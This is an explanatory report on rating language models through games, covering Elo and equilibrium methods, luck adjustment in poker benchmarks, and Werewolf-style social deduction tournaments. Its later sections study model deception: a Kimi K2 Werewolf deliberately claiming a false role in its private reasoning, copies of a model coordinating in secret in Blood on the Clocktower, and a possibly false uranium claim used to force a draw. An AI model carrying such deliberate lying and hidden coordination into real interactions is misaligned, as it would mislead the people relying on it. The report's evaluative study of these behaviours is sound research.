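### Results that go in a circle

Suppose model X beats Y 70% of the time, Y beats Z 70% of the time and Z beats X 70% of the time. Each model averages 50%, so all three receive the same rating, which predicts 50% for every pairing. Every prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, and playing more games narrows the confidence interval without correcting the error.

Balduzzi and colleagues test for this by multiplying the odds that X beats Y, that Y beats Z and that Z beats X. Elo ratings can reproduce all three results only if the product is 1. Here the product is (7/3)³, or 12.7.

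They also found a circle among three Go programs, in which each program usually beat one of the others and lost to the other. A version of AlphaGo that relied on its value network beat one that relied on its policy network 70% of the time. The policy version won every game against the program Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended Elo with two more numbers per player gave the right one in all three. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II as video games where such circles also occur.

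Circles also make the published uncertainty too small. *CHSM8* warns that its intervals are optimistic for this reason and that its ranking is more reliable than its numbers. Evaluators can show any circles by publishing the full table of head-to-head results beside the ratings.

### Copies of models and tasks

A second copy of Z now joins the circle and scores 50% against the original. X loses to both copies, so its average falls to 43%, while Y beats both and rises to 57%. The fitted ratings now put Y 70 points above X, although none of the models has changed.

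Copies of an agent can distort ratings even when the agents don't beat one another in a circle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) considers a case in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. The best-fitting ratings give A about a 78% chance of beating C when there is one copy of each agent, but only 63% when there are ten copies of B. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), adding eight near-copies to a field of eight agents generally made the ranking methods less accurate.

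Real leagues rarely contain exact copies of a model, but they do contain related models. Six of the top ten chess models in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* are versions of Gemini. If they share a weakness, an opponent that happens to exploit it will benefit in its games against each of them.

Averaging scores across tasks causes the same problem. Game Arena covers ten games, including Checkers, Four in a Row and Dots and Boxes. If several of them reward the same skill, a simple average counts that skill several times.

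### Rating models against an equilibrium

One solution is to rate each model against a chosen mixture of opponents instead of averaging over whoever entered. Balduzzi and colleagues find the mixture by imagining a second game, in which two players each choose a model to compete for them. In the circle, at equilibrium, both players pick X, Y and Z a third of the time each. When a copy of Z enters, the two copies split Z's third, so every model still breaks even against the mixture and the ratings remain equal. This method, called Nash averaging, applies only to two-player zero-sum games.

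Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extended the idea to three players so that the choice of tasks becomes part of the game. They applied it to written prompts, but a task could equally be a board game or an opening. The method has four steps:

1. A "king" chooses a model, a "rebel" chooses a model to challenge it, and a "prompt player" chooses the task.
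2. A judge compares the two models on that task. The king earns between −1 and +1 depending on the verdict, and the rebel earns the opposite. The prompt player earns more the further apart the models are, whichever of them wins. The rebel always loses a full point for choosing the king's model, since otherwise both could settle on the same one and no task would separate them.
3. A computer searches for a Nash equilibrium, which gives each of the three players a mixture of choices.
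4. With the rebel's and the prompt player's mixtures fixed, a model's rating is what the king would gain or lose by always choosing that model. The best possible rating is about 0, and weaker models have negative ratings.

To test the protection against copies, the group ranked 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 additions, that model had dropped from first place to well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500. Without the added copies, the two rankings differed only for a few models, by one or two places.

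A simulation by the same group suggests that the rating method can also influence what developers build. When simulated developers kept adding models that maximised Elo, the models specialised in whichever skill the prompts tested most, but they improved across several skills when the developers maximised equilibrium ratings instead.

### What equilibrium ratings cost

A game with three players can have many equilibria, and each may imply different ratings. In one such game, Liu, Gemp and colleagues found 80 equilibria in which every player makes a single fixed choice, and computed 128 with mixed choices. Their procedure selects one equilibrium by starting with the players choosing almost evenly and gradually making them more selective. It treats identical choices as one so that copies don't affect the starting point. The equilibrium it reached was the least risky of the 128 if the players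 failed to coordinate, but a different rule for selecting an equilibrium could produce a different ranking.

The method also needs a result for every pair of models on every task. With 17 models, 500 prompts and eight verdicts per pair on each prompt, that comes to 544,000 verdicts. An LLM judge can supply them fairly cheaply, but full games between expensive models would cost far more. The judge in this experiment was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also ranked first, and the group warns that it may have favoured its own answers.

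Equilibrium ratings are also harder to interpret than Elo ratings. An Elo difference of 100 means the higher-rated model is expected to score 64%, while an equilibrium rating of −0.1 doesn't predict the result of any particular match. Equilibrium ratings also don't reward a model for beating weak opponents heavily, since weak models have little or no weight in the mixture. That makes sense for finding the strongest model, but less sense for a buyer whose system will mostly face weak opponents.

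Lanctot and colleagues criticise Nash averaging for discarding most of the evidence. When they applied it to eight programs on 54 Atari games, the equilibrium used only four games. After they added a human and a random player, it again used four, but only one was the same as before. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on the only task that GPT-4 did not win, and rated GPT-4 equal to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The criticism doesn't fully apply to the three-player method, which gives most weight to tasks that separate strong models rather than to the hardest tasks. But a small share of the prompts still largely determined the ratings that Liu, Gemp and colleagues produced.

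Ignoring duplicate tasks can be a drawback. If an evaluator includes five programming tasks because programming matters most, a method that merges similar tasks removes that emphasis. Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the models. Their favourite voting rule, maximal lotteries, also solves a two-player game, but it removes only the influence of duplicate models, so extra tasks still count as extra votes. Voting can also suit games with more than two players. On human games of seven-player Diplomacy, some of the simpler voting rules they tested predicted the finishing order better than Elo did.

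### Successors since 2025

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to choose among equilibria. The method lets players coordinate their choices, which makes the calculation much easier, and finds the most stable arrangement, in which players would lose as much as possible by switching to any other choice. Several arrangements may qualify, but they all give the same ratings. The paper proves that these ratings always exist and that copies do not affect them. On LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks, four models with different strengths tied for first place: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tie is informative about the models, but it doesn't help someone who must choose one without knowing which tasks matter.

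*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) returns a set of competitive models instead of a ranking. It chooses the mixture of models that does best for the worst-served group of users, such as those who write in a particular language. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a task or user group. It shows that errors in the estimated win rates carry over directly into the equilibrium, and its method corrects for much of this. An equilibrium computed from a few dozen games per pair therefore needs an uncertainty estimate as much as an Elo rating does.

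Evaluators have begun to use equilibrium ratings for Werewolf, where players have different roles, but Elo remains the usual choice for two-player games. For a chess league, a Bradley–Terry fit reported with uncertainty intervals and the full head-to-head table is easier to check than an equilibrium rating, which is most useful as a second calculation. If the two rankings differ, the table should show whether the cause is a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), a family of similar models or an overrepresented task.

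## Separating skill from luck in poker

A poker player can make every decision correctly and still lose for days, so the evaluator has to work out how much of a model's result came from the cards. In 2025, nine language models played no-limit Texas hold'em against one another for five days on PokerBattle.ai, which tbreak credits to the developer Max Pavlov. In hold'em, each player gets two private cards and all players share five more, which are dealt in three stages with betting before the first stage and after each one. Two players must also make forced bets called blinds, which were $10 and $20 in this tournament. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, each model started with $100,000 in play money, and OpenAI's o3 finished first with a profit of $36,691.

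Poker players measure results in bb/100, the number of big blinds (the larger forced bet) won or lost per hundred hands. Over 3,799 hands, o3 won 1,835 big blinds, or 48 bb/100. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong professionals win around 5 bb/100. Chance and weak opponents can both inflate a win rate, so o3's result doesn't show that it plays ten times as well as a professional.

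### What chance and weak opponents contribute

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) found in *AIVAT* that the result of a single hand of two-player hold'em has a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. Dividing that by the square root of the number of hands gives the standard error of the average result. For 3,799 hands, the standard error is 0.21 big blinds per hand, or 21 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). The 95% interval around o3's result would then run from about 7 to 90 bb/100.

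This is a rough guide, because PokerBattle.ai was not a two-player game. Players at a fuller table fold more often, which reduces the variation. But the models' stacks were worth 5,000 big blinds, compared with 100 in the experiment by Burch and colleagues, so a single pot could be enormous. According to TechRadar, o3 won three of the five biggest pots. Singling out the winner adds more luck, because with a standard error of 21 bb/100, the luckiest of nine equally good players would on average finish more than 30 bb/100 ahead.

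Every dollar one model won came from another model. According to the results table quoted by SweetSoftPillow in *AI Poker Tournament Results*, Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, while the top three models won a total of $99,128. One very weak player can therefore make several others look excellent.

Weak opponents can affect a poker win rate more than luck does. In *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), six models played 15 two-player matches of 1,000 hands each, and GPT-5.2 won 143 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). It played 5,000 hands, which gives a standard error of roughly 18 bb/100, so luck is unlikely to explain most of that win, and GPT-5.2's opponents must have played very badly.

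### More hands, or the same hands twice

The simplest way to reduce the effect of luck is to play more hands, but in poker this takes a great many. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by just over 9 big blinds per 100 hands. The standard error for that many hands is about 4.6 big blinds per 100, so the loss was only on the edge of statistical significance. Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers built Claudico, published a comment calling the result a "statistical tie".

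Detecting a professional's edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands with 95% confidence takes about 260,000 hands if the standard deviation is 13 big blinds per hand, since (1.96 × 13/0.05)² ≈ 260,000. At the 38 cents a hand that GPT-5.4 cost in the GTO Wizard tests, those hands would come to about $100,000. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, makes extra hands much cheaper by having models write poker programs that do the playing.

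A second remedy is to play each deal twice with the seats swapped. Suppose model A holds two aces against model B's two kings and wins 40 big blinds. When they replay the deal, B has the aces and wins only 25. Over the pair, A is ahead by 15 big blinds, and neither model had better cards overall. OS Poker, a ladder for AI players on the Softmax site, uses such pairs. The method suits language models better than people because an evaluator can make sure a model has no memory of the first hand. It doesn't remove all luck, since a model may choose randomly between calling and folding, and one different choice can end the hand early.

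Evaluators can also avoid the luck of the cards by grading individual decisions. *PokerBench*, by Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, provides 11,000 fixed situations for this purpose. But Provost and colleagues point out that such a selection doesn't cover everything that happens in full play.

### Subtracting luck from a hand

AIVAT, a method from Burch and colleagues, estimates how much each lucky or unlucky event was worth and subtracts that amount from the player's result. The evaluator needs to know the probability of each event, which for cards comes from the deck. The method can also correct for a player's choices if the evaluator knows how often that player would take each action. A poker program can supply these action probabilities, but a language model usually can't.

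In an invented hand, a language model plays against such a program. Each has put 10 big blinds into the pot, and one shared card is still to come. The model has a 20% chance of getting the heart it needs for a winning flush. If it misses, it loses its 10 big blinds. If it gets the heart, it bets another 15, and the program calls a third of the time and folds otherwise.

If the heart comes, the model wins 25 big blinds when the program calls and 10 when it folds, for an average of 15. Before the card appears, the hand is therefore worth 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × (−10) = −5 to the model. Each correction is the average value before an event minus the value after it:

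| What happens | Chance | Actual result | Correction for the card | Correction for the program's choice | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heart | 80% | −10 | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Heart, program folds | 13.3% | +10 | −20 | +5 | −5 |
| Heart, program calls | 6.7% | +25 | −20 | −10 | −5 |

The card corrections average zero because 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20. The corrections for the program's choice also average zero, so together they remove the swings without changing the long-run average. Mistakes still count, because the model's own decisions receive no correction. If it gets the heart but checks instead of betting, it wins only the 10 big blinds already in the pot. Its adjusted result is then 10 − 20 = −10, 5 big blinds worse than if it had bet.

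In real poker, the values after each event are only estimates. Suppose the evaluator had wrongly valued the heart at 30 instead of 15. The card corrections would become −32 with a heart and +8 without one, which still average zero. The adjusted results would vary more, but their average would still be −5. AIVAT also averages over all the private cards the program could have held. It can do this because the model can't see those cards, so it would have acted the same way whichever ones the program held.

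In the two-player test by Burch and colleagues, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 26.0 chips to 8.1, with a big blind of 2 chips. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so this reduction cuts the hands needed to about a tenth. Detecting an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would take about 25,000 hands instead of 260,000.

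The reduction in the number of hands needed is much smaller when two language models play each other, because the evaluator knows the probabilities of the cards but not those of either player's choices. Correcting only for the cards reduced the standard deviation by 18% in the same test, which means about a third fewer hands are needed for the same precision.

The value estimates must also be fixed before anyone looks at the results. Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), using 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. By tuning the estimates to those hands, they made every player appear to win by more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. By tuning them differently, they obtained "significant" evidence both that each player had won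 and that each had lost.

Facebook AI announced that Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand against five professionals if each chip were worth a dollar. Kim and Sandholm do not dispute the original result, but they note that Pluribus actually finished that experiment with a loss and that AIVAT revealed its superhuman play.

### Language models against a near-equilibrium program

GTO Wizard, a company that makes poker study tools, published its benchmark in March 2026. Its program, GTO Wizard AI, plays close to a Nash equilibrium, so hardly any strategy can beat it in the long run. Each language model played 5,000 two-player hands against it, with both stacks reset to 200 big blinds before every hand. The models received a text description of the game and could not use tools.

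| Player | Chips actually won or lost (bb/100) | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) | Standard error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 | $1,915 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 | 3.9 | $288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 | $323 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 | $72 |
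| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 | $612 |
| Always fold | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 | – |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 | $403 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both won chips from a program that plays far better than they do. Without AIVAT, GPT-5.4 would have appeared to win by 29 big blinds per 100 hands. Averaging over the cards that the program could have held lowers this figure to 5.5. AIVAT then subtracts 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for choices by the program that happened to favor GPT-5.4, which leaves a loss of 17.8.

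The paper's main results mix two kinds of error bar. The error bars on GPT-5.3's −16 ± 3 and GPT-5.4's −17.8 ± 3.7 are one standard error, but the one on Claude Opus 4.6's −20.4 ± 8.6 is about 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% margin. The detailed results in the appendix use the same scale for all the error bars, as does the table above.

The order of GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is uncertain. The gap between GPT-5.3 and Opus is 4.3 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 5.3. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 are clearly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Opus's lead over Gemini is only just outside the margin of error. All four models are far ahead of GPT-4.

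A useful baseline is a player who always folds. This player loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 75 bb/100, minus what it wins when the program folds first. GPT-4 did much worse than this, so it would have lost less by folding every hand. Grok 4's result is statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

The runs cost $5,208 in total and took 1,930 hours of model time. Raising GPT-5.3's reasoning from high to extra high more than tripled its cost, but the improvement of 2 bb/100 was well within the margin of error.

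### Misread cards

GPT-5.3, the best language model, misread the suits in about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they matched. This matters because two cards of the same suit are more likely to make a flush. Provost and colleagues found such errors in every language model they tested and believe these errors explain part of the gap between the models and GTO Wizard AI.

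The harness's card notation may have contributed to the suit errors, because a final "s" can mean either "spades" or "suited". In all five suit errors that the paper prints, the second card is a spade, as in "Qd9s" for the queen of diamonds and nine of spades. Poker players also write "Q9s" for a queen and nine of the same suit. An evaluator could test this explanation by writing out the suits in full. The notation can't account for every misreading, since GPT-4 once described three fives among the shared cards as five of a kind.

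Models can also read the cards correctly and still choose badly. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a "knowing–doing" gap, in which a model's action doesn't follow from its own reasoning. It also reports that the models relied on rules of thumb, misunderstood facts and lost to traditional poker algorithms.

### Newer models and added rules

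*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested two newer models against the same opponent in April and May 2026, also with AIVAT. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 (standard error 2.5) and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 (standard error 2.8). GPT-5.5's result is the best so far for a model with an ordinary prompt, but it is not significantly better than GPT-5.3's. Developers have since released stronger models, so these losses don't show how well language models play at the end of 2026.

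The group also built a harness that classifies the situation, retrieves advice written by expert players and usually limits the model to a few reasonable actions. With the harness, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 13.2 to 5.7 bb/100. A program that always took the first action allowed by the harness's rules also lost 13.2 bb/100.

That comparison weakens the case that these scores measure general reasoning. Provost and colleagues describe the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 as a steep rise in reasoning ability, but a list of poker rules can achieve a similar score without a language model. A model might therefore do well by applying remembered advice. Evaluators can make this less likely by using newly invented betting games.

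### Mistakes that a fixed opponent cannot reveal

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that loses money even against perfect play, such as folding an unbeatable hand. A frequency mistake is an action that belongs in an equilibrium strategy but that the player takes too often or too rarely. Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors is a frequency mistake, but it doesn't lower the player's expected score against an opponent who plays at random.

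A model that never bluffs can also get the same average score against an equilibrium opponent as one that bluffs at the right rate. Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds in the last betting round, and a model with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one can bet 10 more. An equilibrium opponent calls half the time, so a bluff wins 10 half the time and loses 10 half the time. On average it earns nothing, the same as giving up.

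An opponent who noticed the lack of bluffs would stop calling. The model's strong hands would then win 10 big blinds each instead of an average of 15. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents in this way, so the benchmark reveals only expected-value mistakes.

The models probably make many frequency mistakes too. GPT-5.3 in the big blind, facing a raise before the shared cards appear, raises again only with its very best hands and calls with almost everything else, so a second raise reveals how strong its cards are. Provost and colleagues conclude that language models are probably highly exploitable, but they did not measure by how much, which would require an opponent built to exploit the models. Their prompt also gave the models little reason to vary their play. The stated goal was to maximise expected winnings against a program that approximates an equilibrium, and predictable play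 loses almost nothing against such an opponent.

### Do the tournaments agree?

Google added poker to Kaggle Game Arena in February 2026. The top eight models on the poker leaderboard entered a knockout of two-player matches on 2–4 February, and the full leaderboard was due on 4 February. Kelly's announcement came before the final, so it includes no winner or ranking to compare with other tests.

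The underlying test may have covered 900,000 hands. That figure appears in the title of an interview by the poker professional Liv Boeree, quoted by Big Al (2026) in *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions*. If ten models had shared those hands equally, each pair would have played 20,000. Without luck adjustment, the 95% margin would be about 18 bb/100 for a single pairing and 6 bb/100 for a model's average over all its opponents.

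Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) uses tables of ten players. It covers 17 models and 20,000 hands, divided into games of 100 hands. Chips carry over from hand to hand, and a model that loses them all is out for the rest of the game. To reduce the effect of luck, Vals AI had the first ten models play each of ten sets of deals in ten different seatings. It then rated the models with TrueSkill, which uses the finishing order to estimate each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate.

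GPT-5.2 came first with a rating of 1132, and Gemini 3 Flash came third at about a tenth of the cost. DeepSeek V3.2 was rated 1090, 42 points below GPT-5.2. If Vals AI kept TrueSkill's standard settings, GPT-5.2 would finish ahead of DeepSeek in only about 57% of games. GPT-5.1 ranked seven places below its predecessor, GPT-5, but rank is weak evidence of a difference in skill when ratings are this close.

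This format also rewards survival more than the GTO Wizard test does. At a full table, a player who folds every hand loses only about 15 big blinds in 100 hands and finishes ahead of everyone who goes broke. The same policy loses 64.6 big blinds in 100 hands against GTO Wizard AI. Vals AI reports that Gemini 3 Flash did well by playing few hands and betting cautiously, a style that suits this format.

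A different OpenAI model came first in each of PokerBattle.ai, the Vals AI ratings and the GTO Wizard Benchmark. The tests have too few models in common for a proper comparison, but their rankings of the shared models can differ. Grok 4 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on PokerBattle.ai, where it finished third, winning 38 bb/100, while Gemini made a modest profit. Grok did worse against GTO Wizard AI, where it lost 60 bb/100 and Gemini lost 39, a difference slightly larger than chance would easily explain. Grok may have been lucky on PokerBattle.ai, or it may have been better at taking money from weak players. To find out which, an evaluator would have to replay the PokerBattle.ai line-up over many more hands, giving the models the same deals in different seats.

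## Testing persuasion and deception in talking games

In social deduction games, players mislead each other by talking rather than through bets, as in poker, and a side wins largely by getting the group to believe it. Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024), at Google Research, turned the party game Werewolf into a tournament for language models called Werewolf Arena. The French start-up Foaster has since extended their design, and Kaggle released its own version in February 2026.

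### One round of Werewolf

Kaggle's game has eight players: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary Villagers. The Werewolves know each other, but the other players know only their own roles. Suppose that on the first night the Werewolves, Carl and Dora, choose to kill Ben, and the Doctor protects somebody else. The Seer, Anna, may inspect one player each night. She picks Carl and learns that he is a Werewolf. In the morning the moderator announces that Ben is dead and was a Villager, and the seven survivors discuss whom to exile.

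If Anna reveals what she knows, the Werewolves will want to kill her next, but if she keeps quiet, the village may exile an innocent player. If she speaks, Carl can reply that he is the real Seer and that Anna is a Werewolf, and the others cannot check either claim. If they exile Carl, one Werewolf remains against five villagers. If they exile Anna, the moderator reveals that she was the Seer, which exposes Carl's lie, but the village has lost its best source of information. After another killing that night, one more wrong vote would make the two sides equal in number, and the Werewolves would win.

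### Speaking order and house rules

In Werewolf Arena, the models bid for the right to speak, so the game also tests how well they time their interventions. Kaggle's players speak in turn, for at most two rounds a day. Foaster has three rounds, in which each player chooses to attack, defend or analyse, and defenders speak first. A fixed order is easier to reproduce, but the player who speaks or votes last has heard more than the first. Kaggle therefore rotates the order each day.

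Other rules affect how hard it is for each side to win. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats in 500 games under each of four sets of rules. Under the standard rules, the village won 73% of games because the Seer could reveal herself at once and the Doctor could protect her every night. The village's win rate fell to 57% after Kaggle banned the Doctor from protecting itself or the same player two nights in a row, made tied votes end without an elimination, and rotated the speaking and voting order. For comparison, the village would win about 23% of games if it chose each exile at random and the Doctor never saved anyone.

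A model that drew mostly village roles would therefore look better than one that drew mostly Werewolf roles, even if they played equally well. To avoid this, evaluators should have every model play every role and should report the results for each role separately. Rules balanced for one model may also be unbalanced for another, and Kaggle tuned its rules with the model that later led its ranking.

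### Who gets the credit for a team's win

The simplest scoring rule credits every member of the winning team equally. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) uses this rule, defining a model's win rate as the share of games in which its team won. A weak model can win because it has strong teammates, but if the evaluator shuffles the teams often enough, every model plays with a similar mix of good and bad partners.

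Measuring a model's skill can take thousands of games. Suppose a model plays the Seer so well that it raises its team's chance of winning by eight percentage points, but is average in every other role. It plays the Seer in one game out of eight, so its overall win rate rises by only one point. Measuring a win rate to within one point takes about 9,600 games. An evaluator who looks only at the Seer games can detect the eight-point difference with about 150 of them, or 1,200 games in all.

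Filling each team with copies of one model avoids having to divide the credit between different models. Foaster does this, as does *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a set of 22 games that includes Werewolf. The result then describes how well a model works with copies of itself, which may differ from how well it works with other models. In one of Foaster's matches, two Grok 4 Werewolves defended each other so promptly that the village, played by Qwen3, identified them as a pair. Grok 4 might not have given itself away with a different partner.

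Copies of one model can also win without persuading anyone. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a transcript of a game in which a model trained on Werewolf played the villagers. The Seer named two suspects, and the other three villagers repeated the Seer's reasons word for word. One of them, Shirley, repeated in the third person that the suspects were targeting Shirley. All four then voted out a Werewolf. The village won, but three of the four villagers gave no reasoning of their own in the transcript.

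An evaluator can measure persuasion directly by recording what listeners believe before and after each speech. Foaster collects players' voting intentions before and after each daytime message. Asking players for their views during a game might affect how they play afterwards. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) avoids this by asking models what they believe only after all the games have finished. It also distinguishes accusations, which state outright that a player is a Werewolf, from suspicions.

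### Kaggle's results

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rated eight models on 31,472 games. They used the equilibrium method instead of Elo and split each rating into the model's contributions as Werewolf, Seer, Doctor and Villager. The best possible rating is about zero.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10% | −0.01 to +0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% | −0.67 to −0.05 |
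| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72 to −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98 to −0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33 to −3.01 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23% | −6.05 to −4.41 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17 to −4.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93 to −5.63 |

The two Gemini models did well as Werewolves and on the village side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast had negative contributions as the Seer, perhaps because they could not pass on what they knew without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Elo ratings ranked the models in much the same order but did not clearly separate the leaders.

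Three models offered the best value for their cost per game. Of the three, Grok 4.1 Fast was the cheapest, Gemini 3 Flash cost slightly more and played far better, and Gemini 3 Pro cost the most and played best. Flash finished less than half a point behind Pro, so a buyer could reasonably choose Flash.

The harness may account for some of the differences. It instructs each model to put its team's victory ahead of its own survival. When the record of a game grows too long for a model's context window, the harness keeps only the latest 75%, so a model with a smaller window may lose an early claim that would expose a liar. A model also loses its turn if the harness repeatedly fails to parse its reply.

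Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) presents Werewolf as a test of communication, teamwork and deduction for companies that use several AI agents together. The ranking is good evidence of how well models play Werewolf, but it doesn't hold even in Kaggle's other game of hidden information, two-player poker, where Gemini 3 Pro finished eighth of ten and lost 15 big blinds per hundred hands.

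### Foaster's lies and counter-claims

Foaster used a smaller game with two Werewolves and four villagers, including a Seer and a Witch, who can save one player and poison another. The players also elect a mayor, who breaks tied votes. Seven models took part, and each pair played ten matches with balanced roles, for 210 matches in total. The Decoder reports each model's rating and how often it succeeded in manipulating the village as a Werewolf.

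| Model | Elo | Manipulation success, day 1 | Manipulation success, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1492 | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1261 | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 | 1130 | 53% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 980 | 14% | 0% |

Foaster attributes the falls on day 2 to the growing amount of information, which makes a lie harder to maintain. But each model played only about 30 matches as a Werewolf, so chance could easily explain Gemini's fall of 16 points. GPT-5's lead is much too large for chance to explain. It won 58 of its 60 matches (96.7%), so it lost at most two as a villager. It was therefore hard to manipulate as well as good at manipulating, at least against these six opponents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a strong villager, reasoning carefully and defending itself well.

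Foaster pairs each public message with the model's private reasoning. In one match, a Kimi K2 Werewolf mentioned that the Werewolves had targeted Alice, which only they and the Witch could know. When Alice challenged it, the model claimed to be the Witch. In its private reasoning, it described the claim as "my only play to survive" and predicted that the real Witch would not want to come forward. The false claim was therefore deliberate, not the result of confusion about its role. The lie worked for a while, but the real Witch eventually exposed it by using her poison.

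### Lying and catching liars

A single rating can hide a large difference between a model's skill at deceiving and its skill at detecting deception. *WOLF*, by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, measures the two separately in Werewolf and reports that language models can deceive convincingly but remain weak at spotting deception. In Resistance, a game in which hidden Spies sabotage missions, He and colleagues found that the gap varies by model. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of ten models on the honest side, 1296, but a middling 1076 as a Spy. The small model Qwen2.5-3B was rated 603 on the honest side and 1050 as a Spy. Such gaps arise partly because the game favors one side, so He and colleagues also measured the gap when every player moves at random.

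Their ten models are small or old by late-2026 standards. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) tested newer models in 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. Copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. Building the harness and running the games cost about $20,000, or roughly $50 a game. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to winning 92% of games between the two.

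In one game, Astra's evil leader claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. A teammate privately suggested that the leader accuse it, because the teammate's power would still work after its death. The village executed the teammate, and a good player then used a special power to confirm the accusation. The leader became the most trusted player, and its team won. The plan required two copies of the model to agree in secret and anticipate how a truthful opponent would interpret the evidence.

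### Games that allow lying without requiring it

A model playing a Werewolf must hide its role to have much chance of winning, and Kaggle prompts it to put winning first, so its lies don't show that it would deceive anyone unasked. A poor result is also ambiguous, because the model may be bad at lying or reluctant to lie. A game with negotiation can provide better evidence if an honest player can also win.

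In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 models play 54 two-player matches of a war game on a small grid. Each player sees only the area around its own units and buildings. A player can win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or by collecting enough uranium, building a missile silo and launching a nuclear weapon. Players can also send free messages and propose a ceasefire, peace or surrender. The prompt contains no instruction to lie.

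The models negotiated constantly but accepted only three of 46 ceasefires, one of 14 peace proposals and three of 59 demands for surrender. Distrust probably explains few of these refusals. Peace earns one point and a win earns three, so a model that expects to win should refuse peace even from an honest opponent. A ceasefire stops tanks but not nuclear launches, so it is risky even if the other side keeps its word.

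Ricci describes two patterns as deception that emerged without instruction. One is that eventual losers made threats or boasts in 28% of their messages near the end of the match. But winners did so in 27% of theirs, and in the nuclear matches the loser could not have known that a launch was coming. A program also identified the threats by searching for words such as "destroy" and "launch", so the figures measure tone and are poor evidence of lying.

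The other pattern is that players mentioned anything nuclear in only 14% of the turns in which they built a silo, whereas they announced tank production in 41%. In 36% of the silo turns, the message was about something harmless, such as the economy. Ricci acknowledges that the models may simply have left the silo out of a short optional message. Even if they concealed it on purpose, keeping a military secret from an enemy is different from making a false statement.

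The match that ended in peace is a clearer case. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote to GLM 5.2, "I have 25 uranium now and my silo is operational". A launch required 25 units, but according to the game's record, DeepSeek had 24. GLM, which had only 11, believed the threat and accepted a draw, so the false claim helped DeepSeek. It could still have been a mistake, for example if DeepSeek had counted the next turn's uranium early, and one message isn't enough to tell whether it was.

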